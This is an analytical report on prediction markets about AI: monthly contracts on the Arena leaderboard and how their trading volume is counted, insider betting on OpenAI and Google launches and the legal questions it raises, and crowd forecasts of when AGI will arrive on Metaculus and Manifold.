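Companies can also test several versions of a model on Arena before release and choose the one that scores best. According to Zhang, the large laboratories do this under anonymous labels, sometimes with dozens of versions. Some of the chosen version's apparent advantage may be luck. With a margin of error of 9 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 7 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this error, but the laboratory would still have chosen the version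 that Arena's visitors liked best, even if another was more accurate. Zhang also reports that the leading companies' main models receive a disproportionate share of Arena's comparisons, which has led to accusations of bias. Arena earns money by selling private testing to the companies it ranks.

Other rankings often differ from Arena's. Scale AI, a data company, also ranks models by human votes. In its *SEAL Showdown* from around early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied for first and Gemini 3 Pro tied for third, while Gemini 3 Pro was winning Kalshi's monthly contracts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines standard tests, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Google also led Arena that month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits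 Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon on the same index in November. Fable 5.2 was eighth in Arena's text table at the end of that month, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and first on Arena's separate web development board.

### The results so far

DeFi Rate compiled the monthly results from the two exchanges' data feeds. Accrue, another tracking site, shows the same Polymarket winner and total for January 2026 and, in *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, for October 2025.

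| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $291,000 |
| September 2025 | Google | $2.9 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $92,000 |
| October 2025 | Google | $4.7 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $279,000 |
| November 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $810,000 |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $471,000 |
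| January 2026 | Google | $29.0 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $1.5 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $559,000 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $21.1 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $1.4 million |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $11.9 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $905,000 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $56,000 |
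| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None | $1.7 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | Claude Opus 5 Max | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2 million | None | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None | $97,000 |

In October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Google while all three of Kalshi's contracts settled at zero, probably because Kalshi had not listed the winning model. Argon was already first on Arena in the second week of October. Google did not announce Carbon until 28 October, and Carbon first appeared on the text table in the week of 9–15 November, according to IT之家. So Argon probably still led on 31 October, without a Kalshi contract of its own. A change of leader could also explain the split, but only if it happened in the two hours between Kalshi's check at 10 a.m. and Polymarket's at noon.

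A Kalshi trader who expected an unlisted Google model to win could still have profited by buying "no" on all three listed models. The missing models are a bigger problem for an analyst, who might scale the listed prices to total 100%, as if one of those models had to win. That would have misled her in July, September and October 2026, when no listed model won.

### What $7.5 million on Meituan represents

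The most traded contract in Polymarket's January 2026 event was on Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that also builds AI models. PolymarketScan's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists its volume as $7,527,608 of the $28.8 million total. Mistral, a French laboratory, came next with $7.3 million, and Google, which won, had $1.7 million. Near the end, Meituan's price was 0.1 cents and Google's was 99.8 cents. In October 2025, Microsoft's contract also had more volume than the winner's, with $1.1 million to Google's $417,000, and settled at zero.

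The $7.5 million that Polymarket reports for Meituan is notional volume, which counts every share that changes hands as $1, whatever the buyer paid. Polymarket's head of data has said that Kalshi also reports volume this way, according to the financial news site Anue. A trader who buys 10,000 Meituan shares at 0.1 cents spends $10 and adds $10,000 to the total. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* counts the dollars that traders paid, which came to $258,000 from 551 traders. Struct's figure for Mistral is $266,000 from 517 traders. Both amounts are about 3.5% of the reported volume. They may still be too high, because Struct lists the buyer and the seller of each trade separately and may add the two.

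Double counting of that kind was common. *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) found that most public dashboards added both sides of every Polymarket trade. Slivkoff is a researcher at Paradigm, an investment firm that owns part of Kalshi. In one of his examples, a trader sold 10,000 "yes" shares for $90. One buyer took 3,157 of them for $28. Polymarket matched the rest with a person who was selling "no" shares in the same market, and redeemed each pair of "yes" and "no" for $1. The "no" seller received $6,781 and the "yes" seller got the remaining $62. The trade can be counted as $10,000 in notional volume, as the $90 in cash that went to the person who placed the order, or as the roughly $6,810 in cash that went to the people on the other side. Slivkoff accepts any of these measures, since the two cash figures come out about equal over weeks of trading, but he rejects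 adding both sides together.

The last trades on Meituan look more like lottery tickets than forecasts. One account repeatedly sold "yes" shares, usually 1,000 for $1, which would pay the buyer $1,000 if Meituan reached first place. Some buyers may have wanted trading volume, hoping it would earn them Polymarket's expected token. At 0.1 cents a share, $1,000 buys $1 million of recorded volume. The trades are consistent with that explanation but don't establish why anyone made them.

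Reported liquidity can also mislead. In July 2026, traders had $209,000 of standing orders on a Meituan contract with a price of zero, according to Orrery's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of July*. Those orders are almost no help in judging how easily someone could trade on the real contest between Google and Anthropic.

Notional counting may also explain why Schwarz found only $25 million of trading on AI from January 2024 to early March 2026, while Polymarket reported $110 million on the best-model question alone from August 2025 to February 2026. In January, the losing companies had about $27 million of notional volume. If traders paid 3.5% of that in cash, as they did for Meituan and Mistral, and nearly full price for Google, they spent about $2.6 million on the event, or 9% of the reported total. At the same rate, the seven months would come to roughly $10 million, well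 within Schwarz's figure. The true amount was probably higher, because shares of serious contenders such as OpenAI cost more than 0.1 cents earlier in the month. Schwarz's selection of markets could also account for part of the difference. He counted some dozens of AI markets, and this series alone would have 77 or more over the seven months, with at least 11 companies in each month.

### Whether the prices add to the leaderboard

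In 12 of the 14 month-to-month steps in the table, the company that won one month also won the next, so naming last month's winner would have been right 86% of the time. A forecaster who gave that company an 86% chance every month would have had a Brier score of 0.12, although she could only have known to choose 86% in hindsight. Market prices add little information unless they do better than this. The rule works less well for Kalshi's question, because the same model won twice in a row in only 7 of the 14 steps.

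A good test would compare the prices 30 days and 7 days before each settlement with that simple rule, but the newsletters and tracking sites preserve too few prices, on irregular dates. About five days before the end of April 2026, Anthropic was at 91 cents and OpenAI at 9, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*. In mid-June, Anthropic was at 90% to win that month. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed Google at 97.25% and Anthropic at 1.45%. Each time, traders favoured the company that had won the month before. Anthropic went on to win in April and June, so the simple rule would have picked the same winners.

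Late in the month, market prices are better compared with the Arena leaderboard, which is public. A price of 97% for the current leader a week before the deadline mostly reflects how rarely the lead changes in a week. Prices from before the two changes of winner, in February and October 2026, would be more informative. If traders had already raised Anthropic's price in January, or Google's in September, they would have known something the leaderboard could not show. The surviving prices do not cover either case.

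Longer forecasts depend less on the current ranking. In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and 65% at the end of June, according to *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025). Anthropic led at the end of both months. These misses are weak evidence of bad forecasting, because one change of leader in February caused both, but they suggest that traders gave Google's lead too much weight. In the table, the same company was on top three months later in 8 of 12 cases, and six months later in only 2 of 9. The cases overlap heavily and reflect two changes of leader, so these counts are a rough guide at best.

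Kubinec also describes a year-long Kalshi market on the best model of 2025. In November 2024, traders initially favoured OpenAI. They raised xAI's chance to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, and Google's to more than 91% after Gemini 3 came out in November. Kubinec notes that they had favoured Google well before that release, but Google's previous model had been winning the monthly contracts since at least August. Traders also put the chance of a Chinese model reaching first place above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but had cut it to about 2% by December. Prices moved quickly after public news, but cases where they moved before it are much harder to find.

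### What buyers, suppliers and regulators could learn

A company choosing an AI model for its staff can learn from the contract price which developer's model will probably be first with Arena's voters, but not by how much or at what cost. In October, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 28 points behind Argon, so voters would have preferred Argon about 54% of the time. Flash cost a little over a third as much to run. Many buyers would choose the cheaper model, and a contract on first place doesn't help them decide. A company that builds websites would learn more from Arena's web-development board, where Anthropic led in November, and more still from trying the models on its own work. Zhang cites a 2024 survey in which 72% of enterprises developing AI systems ran their own evaluations.

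Suppliers of AI models can get more specific information from the prices, especially near the end of a month. In late April, OpenAI's price of 9 cents implied roughly a 9% chance that it would overtake Anthropic within five days, most likely with a new release. A rival planning its own announcement might find that useful. But OpenAI's staff knew far more than the traders did, and Kalshi forbids people with important private information to bet on its related yearly contract, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*.

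The stakes may also be too small to reward much outside research. Kalshi may ask a member to account for a position above $25,000 on one model. Other contracts would suit a planner better if people traded them. Orrery listed a contract on whether any model would reach an Arena score of 1,600 by the end of 2026, a question about how fast the whole field is improving. It showed a 27% chance on $470 of volume, and the 1,650 version showed 12% with no trades.

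First place on Arena is nearly irrelevant to a regulator worried about dangerous abilities. That November, when traders left about 1% for every company except Google and Anthropic, OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A regulator who used the best-model price to decide which company to watch would have had almost no reason to look at OpenAI.

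## Bets on AI product launches and the use of inside information

People also bet on when AI companies will release their products. A typical contract pays $1 if OpenAI releases a named model or app by a stated date. A release date is one company's decision, unlike first place on Arena, which depends on thousands of voters and several competing companies. Some of the company's staff know the date days or weeks before the public does, and trading on Polymarket in late 2025 suggested that some of them were using that knowledge to bet.

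### The OpenAI bets

In October 2025, OpenAI launched a web browser built around ChatGPT. In the 40 hours before the announcement, 13 new cryptocurrency wallets, which serve as trading accounts on Polymarket, appeared and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The financial data company Unusual Whales identified the wallets, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relayed the company's figures from a Wired report.

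A smaller episode followed in December, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet over the previous week that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of these accounts together made more than $13,000.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee. According to Gizmodo, an internal investigation found that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". By then, Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as probable insider bets on OpenAI's products, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

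The dismissal is the best-supported part of this story, because OpenAI could check what the employee knew and when. But Gizmodo's account does not identify the employee or the bets, so it does not confirm that any of the flagged wallets belonged to OpenAI staff. The trades are also well established, since Polymarket's transactions are on a public blockchain. Claims about who made them and what those people knew are inferences from the timing and size of the trades and the age of the wallets.

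That inference can go wrong when analysts choose which wallets to examine after they know the result. Suppose 1,000 people with no private information each open a wallet and bet on a different launch at 20 cents a share. If the prices are fair, about 200 will win. Those 200 new wallets would look like evidence of a leak to anyone who had not seen the 800 that lost.

The browser bets are harder to explain by luck. The 13 wallets bet an average of about $23,800, which is a lot for a first bet, and they all appeared within two days of the launch. Even so, one person could have opened all 13, or several traders could have acted on the same rumour. The GPT-5.2 bets are weaker evidence of inside information. The accounts made an average of a little over $3,000, and the contract allowed two days' leeway, so a trader who followed the gossip about OpenAI might have done as well.

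### The Google case

On 27 May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, over bets on the company's "Year in Search", an annual list of the most popular searches. The CFTC sued him the same day. The contracts concerned celebrities, but the alleged method, betting on inside information, would work equally well for an AI launch.

The Justice Department's announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, alleges that Spagnuolo risked about $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon, and made a profit of about $1.2 million. These claims remain allegations. According to *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, a summary of both complaints by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Spagnuolo allegedly opened the confidential data on about 15 October, through an internal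 tool with a red "Confidential" banner, and began betting the next day. On 27 November he allegedly looked again, learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, and about three hours later bet on d4vd at odds near zero.

Entrepreneur's *A Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million* puts that bet at only $381 and calls it his most lucrative. Most of the money probably went on outcomes traders already considered likely. Prosecutors say his bets were almost always right. If he held his shares until the contracts resolved, his $2.75 million in stakes returned about $3.95 million, so he paid an average of about 70 cents for each share that paid $1. That price would fit bets that celebrities few people expected on the list would not make it, although Morrison Foerster describes the bets as on outcomes the market thought unlikely.

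Other traders were the first to notice, and speculated on Discord and X that AlphaRaccoon worked at a technology company. Spagnuolo then allegedly deleted the username and moved his winnings through services that hide who owns cryptocurrency. According to the CFTC, the online discussion helped its investigation.

CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reported that a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond. Google placed him on leave. He faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, with maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years. The CFTC wants him to give up the profits, pay penalties and accept a permanent trading ban. On 2 September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

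### Whether the law covers these bets

Under the CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, trading on private information is an offence only if somebody misappropriated the information, for example by breaking a duty of confidentiality to an employer. An analyst who works out a launch date from job advertisements does not break the rule. But if a worker at the cloud supplier in the earlier example bet on the launch, and his contract required him to keep customers' plans secret, the bet could be fraud. The law therefore excludes from the market some of the scattered knowledge that advocates want prices to reflect.

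Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes three defence arguments from Wired. The first is that the bets were not swaps, so the Commodity Exchange Act does not apply. The engineer's lawyers say that treating them as swaps would turn even a charity raffle into a financial instrument. The second is that the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen in Zurich who bet on a foreign exchange. Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but a company based in Panama formally runs its main exchange, which is closed to Americans. The third is that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

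The first argument, which state governments are also using against Kalshi, has been succeeding in New York. On 10 November 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that sports contracts on Novig, another exchange, were not swaps, because the events had no potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence" of the kind the law requires. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) quotes a gaming lawyer who counted ten rulings on sports contracts by federal courts in that circuit, all in favour of the states. McMahon's decision does not bind the judge in Spagnuolo's case, who could also find that Google's search rankings have more commercial importance than a football match.

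In *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, Sidley, another law firm, expects the government to find this harder to prove than in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier. Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke of using military secrets to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom American forces captured in January 2026. Maduro's removal could affect oil prices, while the order of Google's list mostly affects Google. The question is open even in Van Dyke's case. Judge Margaret Garnett refused in late October to dismiss the charges and held that whether his contracts were swaps depended on facts still in dispute, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). Jury selection was due to begin on 7 December 2026.

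The wire fraud charge does not depend on the definition of a swap, but prosecutors must show that the information was Google's property. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who had worked at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought collectibles that he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. Sidley explains that, under the ruling, confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the company. The complaint in the Google case therefore describes at length how a coordinated release brings in users and advertising revenue. Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all* quotes the complaint as saying that Google restricted the data to "only a limited number of employees". But Google told CBS News that the tool was available to all its employees, which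 the defence may use to argue that the company did not treat the data as very valuable.

A secret AI launch date would probably fit both legal tests better than a list of celebrities. The release of a leading model can take customers from competitors and force other businesses to rebuild products, so a contract on it resembles an ordinary commercial hedge. A laboratory can also show that it loses something when a rival learns the date early. The remaining obstacles are practical, because prosecutors would have to connect an anonymous wallet to a person who knew the date, and both that person and the exchange may be outside the United States.

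### Rules at AI companies and exchanges

Employers can restrict these bets without settling what counts as a swap. After the dismissal, OpenAI reminded its staff that they may not use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information reported that more companies were extending their share-trading policies to cover these sites. Sidley advises other companies to check their policies, because many cover only publicly traded securities. Staff at a private AI company may have no public shares to trade but can still bet on its next product, and such a policy would not cover those bets.

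Polymarket at first welcomed informed bets. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that the exchange creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Kalshi bans insider trading, and in the same week as the OpenAI report it barred two people for it, an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for California governor. The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on the two cases that month, warning that such trades may violate existing anti-fraud law and reminding exchanges of their duty to police their own markets.

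Enforcement has grown since then. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into how customers of both exchanges might be using private information (The Next Web, 2026). Around the same time, according to Sidley, one leading exchange said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in markets where insiders are most likely. Polymarket reported Van Dyke to the authorities (Știrile ProTV, *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*).

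Kalshi suspended Mark Robert Moran for trading on contracts about his own campaign for the US Senate, and Moran sued the company for $15 million. On 30 November 2026, Kalshi asked a federal court in Virginia to dismiss the suit, according to *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026).

Employer checks would probably stop a careless OpenAI employee from betting under his own name. They would do much less to stop a friend who got inside information from him, because the friend's account would list an employer with no connection to AI.

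### What insiders do to the price

The argument for letting insiders trade is that they know the answer, so their trades make the price more accurate. If a launch is two days away and a "yes" share trades at 30 cents, every share an insider buys moves the price towards the truth, and the public can see that price for free. On this view, banning insiders protects gamblers but makes the forecast worse, and the forecast is the main reason for anyone else to care about the market.

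Van Dyke's alleged bets show how much an insider can know that other traders don't. He placed 13 bets worth about $30,000 and made $409,881, according to the AFP report that Știrile ProTV carried. If all of them won and he held them to the end, he paid an average of about 7 cents a share, when an accurate price would have been close to $1. Traders had therefore put the chance of these events at roughly 7%.

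However, an insider's profit depends on buying before the price catches up. She therefore has reason to trade quietly, split her money among several wallets and stop before anyone notices. The public benefits from her knowledge only to the extent that she fails to hide it. The $381 bet on d4vd may have given other traders almost no information, since many people will sell a share that looks hopeless for a fraction of a cent.

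Inside information can also be out of date. Sidley notes that Spagnuolo allegedly bet first on Kendrick Lamar, who was leading when he opened the data in October, and switched after the data changed. Any effect of his early bets on the price would have pushed it towards the wrong answer. Launch dates also change. An engineer who bets in early November on a release planned for the 20th may be right about the plan at the time, but the company may drop it a week later.

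Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a market maker thinks that a launch this month has a 40% chance. A share α of her customers are insiders, who buy "yes" if the launch is coming and sell it if it isn't. The rest buy or sell at random. An order to buy is then a sign that the launch may be coming, so to break even she must charge the probability of a launch given that somebody wants to buy:

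ask = 0.4(1 + α) / (0.4(1 + α) + 0.6(1 − α)).

By the same reasoning, the most she can pay a seller is

bid = 0.4(1 − α) / (0.4(1 − α) + 0.6(1 + α)).

Suppose a market maker trades shares that have a 40% chance of paying $1. If 10% of her customers are insiders, she sells at 45 cents and buys at 35. If half are insiders, she sells at 67 cents and buys at 18. An ordinary trader who buys at 67 cents loses 27 cents on average, and people who notice this will leave. Their departure raises the proportion of insiders, which widens the gap between her prices again. When only insiders are left, she has to charge $1 and pay nothing, and trading stops.

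The formulas also show that each side of the debate is partly right. One purchase moves her estimate from 40% to 45% when there are few insiders and from 40% to 67% when there are many, so more insiders make each trade more informative but leave fewer people willing to trade. Bartlett's study of Kalshi suggests that the market can survive a good deal of insider trading as long as other traders keep losing. Launch contracts are unusually bad value for those traders, because in the last few days most of the remaining uncertainty is about a decision that somebody has already made.

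### Leaks and control over the outcome

Paying people for inside information means paying them to breach their employer's trust. An employee may gain a few thousand dollars while his employer loses the advantage of surprise, which could be worth far more. The loss is largest when the market price is most accurate. If Van Dyke's bets had moved the price enough for strangers to notice, the change could have warned Maduro's guards. An AI laboratory would suffer less from a leaked launch date, but a price accurate enough to help an outsider would also help the laboratory's competitors.

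A trader who can change the result is more dangerous than one who only knows it. For example, an engineer who signs off the final safety tests for a new model could buy 50,000 "no" shares for $10,000 when the contract on a release by 31 December trades at 80 cents. If he then reports a fault that takes three weeks to investigate and the release misses the deadline, he collects $50,000. Someone holding "yes" shares would have the opposite incentive and might pass a model that needed more work. In either case, the bet would make the release decision less reliable, and the price would still look accurate afterwards. Moran's trades on his own election raise a similar concern, as would bets by laboratory staff on whether their company will pause training.

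The amounts traded on launch contracts are probably too small to corrupt many well-paid engineers. But a person who can delay a launch needs only one large bet to profit from doing so. A sponsor who adds money to such a market to encourage research would also increase the reward for manipulating it.

### Who benefits from two days' notice

If all 13 browser wallets belonged to insiders and their bets pushed the price close to $1, an outsider watching the market would have learned the launch date at most 40 hours early. A competitor could have used that time to move up an announcement, and a journalist could have called her sources and prepared a story. But both would have had to judge whether the jump came from insiders or from one uninformed gambler, because Unusual Whales published its analysis long after the launch.

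The notice would be much less useful to the risk owner at the software company, whose product depends on the laboratory's old model. Suppose the laboratory will withdraw that model on the day it launches the new one, and that testing a second supplier costs $10,000, takes three weeks, and would cut the cost of a sudden withdrawal from $200,000 to $50,000. The test is worth buying if the chance of a launch is above 10,000 / 150,000, or about 7%, so she should already have ordered it when the price was 37 cents. If insiders push the price to 95 cents two days before the launch, she no longer has time to finish the test.

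A short warning of a launch could help some outsiders. A company's security team might put more people on duty if it expected the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a customer-service manager could postpone a change to her own system. These benefits are small and depend on watching the right contract during the right two days. A planner gains more from an accurate price several weeks ahead, when the company itself may not have settled on a date and insiders have less private information to trade on.

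## Markets and crowd forecasts on when AGI will arrive

Nobody has private knowledge of when AGI will arrive, as a few engineers do about the release of their company's next AI model. In 2025 and 2026, the central dates forecast on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket ranged from 2027 to 2046. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, because each platform has its own rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, and some of the rules describe events that could happen many years apart.

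### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts the two questions that people quote most. The first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020 under the author name Anthony. In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it requires a single AI system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the standard that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
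- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles that mostly depend on common sense;
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

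The author chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. He also required the system to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem. This prevents a developer from qualifying by bundling four specialised programs together.

A developer can settle the question by demonstrating the system or by making a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. The question can therefore resolve on a company's statement, even though its criteria are based on tests. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

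The second question, on the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020 and has harder criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them so that traders can bet on the same event. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists three other tests: controlling a robot well enough to assemble a one-eighth-scale model car; MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; and APPS, a set of programming problems. The tasks in this question need only be possible for some humans.

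### How the medians have moved

The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the four researchers checked it.

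The later forecasts below come from dated copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from Metaculus' question lists. The source for February 2026 is Longterm Wiki.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general" | "First general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
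| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | not available | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | not available |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question moved about 40 years earlier, then two or three years later. An undated copy of the question, from when it had 1,499 forecasters, shows a median of April 2030. By August 2025 it had 1,741 forecasters and a median more than two years later.

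The median date for the easier question slipped further, moving 16 months later in the 11 months between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, so the expected wait grew from under 20 months to about 25. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower AI progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

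The Atari game may explain the contradiction. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarised a February post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI systems had reportedly met the other three criteria. A summary of a social media post is weak evidence of this, especially for the Turing test, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. But if only the game remains, the forecast depends on whether anybody will train a unified system to play it under these rules. Laboratories have little commercial reason to do this, so the median could move later even while AI improves quickly.

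The median also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In June 2026 they gave the easier question a 25% chance of resolving by 11 November 2026 and a 25% chance of resolving after March 2032. For the harder question, the middle half of the forecast in October 2025 ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a range of nearly 17 years that a report leaves out if it says only "AGI in 2033".

### Play-money markets on Manifold

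Manifold's users write their own AGI questions, and the resulting forecasts are sometimes inconsistent. About 1,100 people have traded in *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. In May 2026 it displayed 2046. Manifold's copy of Metaculus's harder question, which requires passing four tests including a similar one, had 23 traders and displayed 2036 on an undated page. Passing all four tests should take at least as long as passing the one, so although the pages may be from different months, the ten-year gap suggests that at least one price was far off.

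Manifold displays the "expected" year, which is a mean, while Metaculus displays a median. A mean is sensitive to small chances of very late dates. If traders gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2100, the median would be 2030 and the mean 2037. A gap between the Manifold and Metaculus dates may therefore come partly from comparing a mean with a median.

Some of these markets also depend heavily on the person who wrote them. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and the remaining traders had to discuss what should decide the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed, and one trader refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. Another trader bet no because of the Montezuma's Revenge requirement and the "unified" rule. In Manifold's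 *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the probability at 76%, and the market resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

### Announcements, tests and jobs

The Information reported, apparently in December 2025, that prices on the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce the following year that it had developed AGI. At the time, Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in two Manifold markets, so a trader could think AGI was close and still expect the OpenAI contracts to pay nothing.

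Metaculus users seem to have thought an announcement less likely than the exchanges' traders did. At the end of October 2025 they gave a 1% chance that any major laboratory would claim AGI before the end of the year. At that rate, the chance over a full year would be about 6%, roughly half of what the traders gave for OpenAI alone. The difference may exist because Metaculus users expected claims to become more likely in 2026, or because the traders overpaid for an exciting outcome, as buyers of cheap contracts on Kalshi generally do.

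Economic definitions of AGI describe a different event. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes the stricter definition that the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its survey of experts. The AI must outperform experts in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date for this was 2050.

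A translation agency deciding whether to train junior staff for 20-year careers cares mostly about whether cheap AI translators will take its work. That could happen without any company announcing AGI or any system playing Montezuma's Revenge, and none of the contracts or Metaculus questions would pay out or resolve on it. They could, however, resolve on events that matter little to the agency. If OpenAI announced AGI next spring, traders holding "yes" shares would expect to be paid, but the agency's customers might carry on as before because the new system was expensive or made legal errors. If a university team built a system that passed all four of Metaculus's easier tests, the question would resolve even if the team made no claim about AGI and nobody could buy the system.

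Sarma and colleagues add that a capability can exist in a laboratory years before people use it widely, and that people can use it widely before it measurably affects the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The wording of a question alone can also change forecasts by decades. In one survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to match people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116.

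Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys partly because platforms need checkable criteria, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. This does not explain all the disagreement, because people in the same organisation who look at the same data and accept the same definition still give very different dates.

### Why a ten-year price can be wrong and stay wrong

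A long wait also makes a market price less informative, because a bet ties up the trader's money until the contract resolves. Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if AI meets an agreed economic definition within ten years, and "yes" trades at 30 cents. A trader who is certain this won't happen can buy a "no" share for 70 cents and collect $1 in ten years, a return of 3.6% a year. If government bonds pay 5% a year, she will buy those instead, even though she thinks the "yes" price is 30 cents too high.

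The same reasoning gives a range of prices that a trader will ignore. Let p be her probability, r the yearly return she could earn elsewhere, T the number of years until the contract resolves and c the price of a "yes" share. Spending c on a "yes" share gives her an average payout of p after T years. Investing c elsewhere gives her c(1 + r)^T. She therefore buys "yes" only if

c < p / (1 + r)^T.

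A "no" share costs 1 − c and pays 1 − p on average, so she buys "no" only if (1 − c)(1 + r)^T is less than 1 − p, which means

c > 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T.

Between these two prices she does nothing. With r at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Her probability | Years to resolution | She buys "yes" below | She buys "no" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 18 cents | 57 cents |
| 2% | 5 | 1.6 cents | 23 cents |

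The range is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T wide, whatever her probability is. When r is 5%, the width is about 5 cents for a one-year contract, 22 cents for five years and 39 cents for ten, so the one-year contracts on OpenAI's announcement are much less affected than a contract on AGI by 2036 would be. For a contract on an unlikely event, the range lies almost entirely above her own probability. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents for years even if every careful trader believes the chance is 2%.

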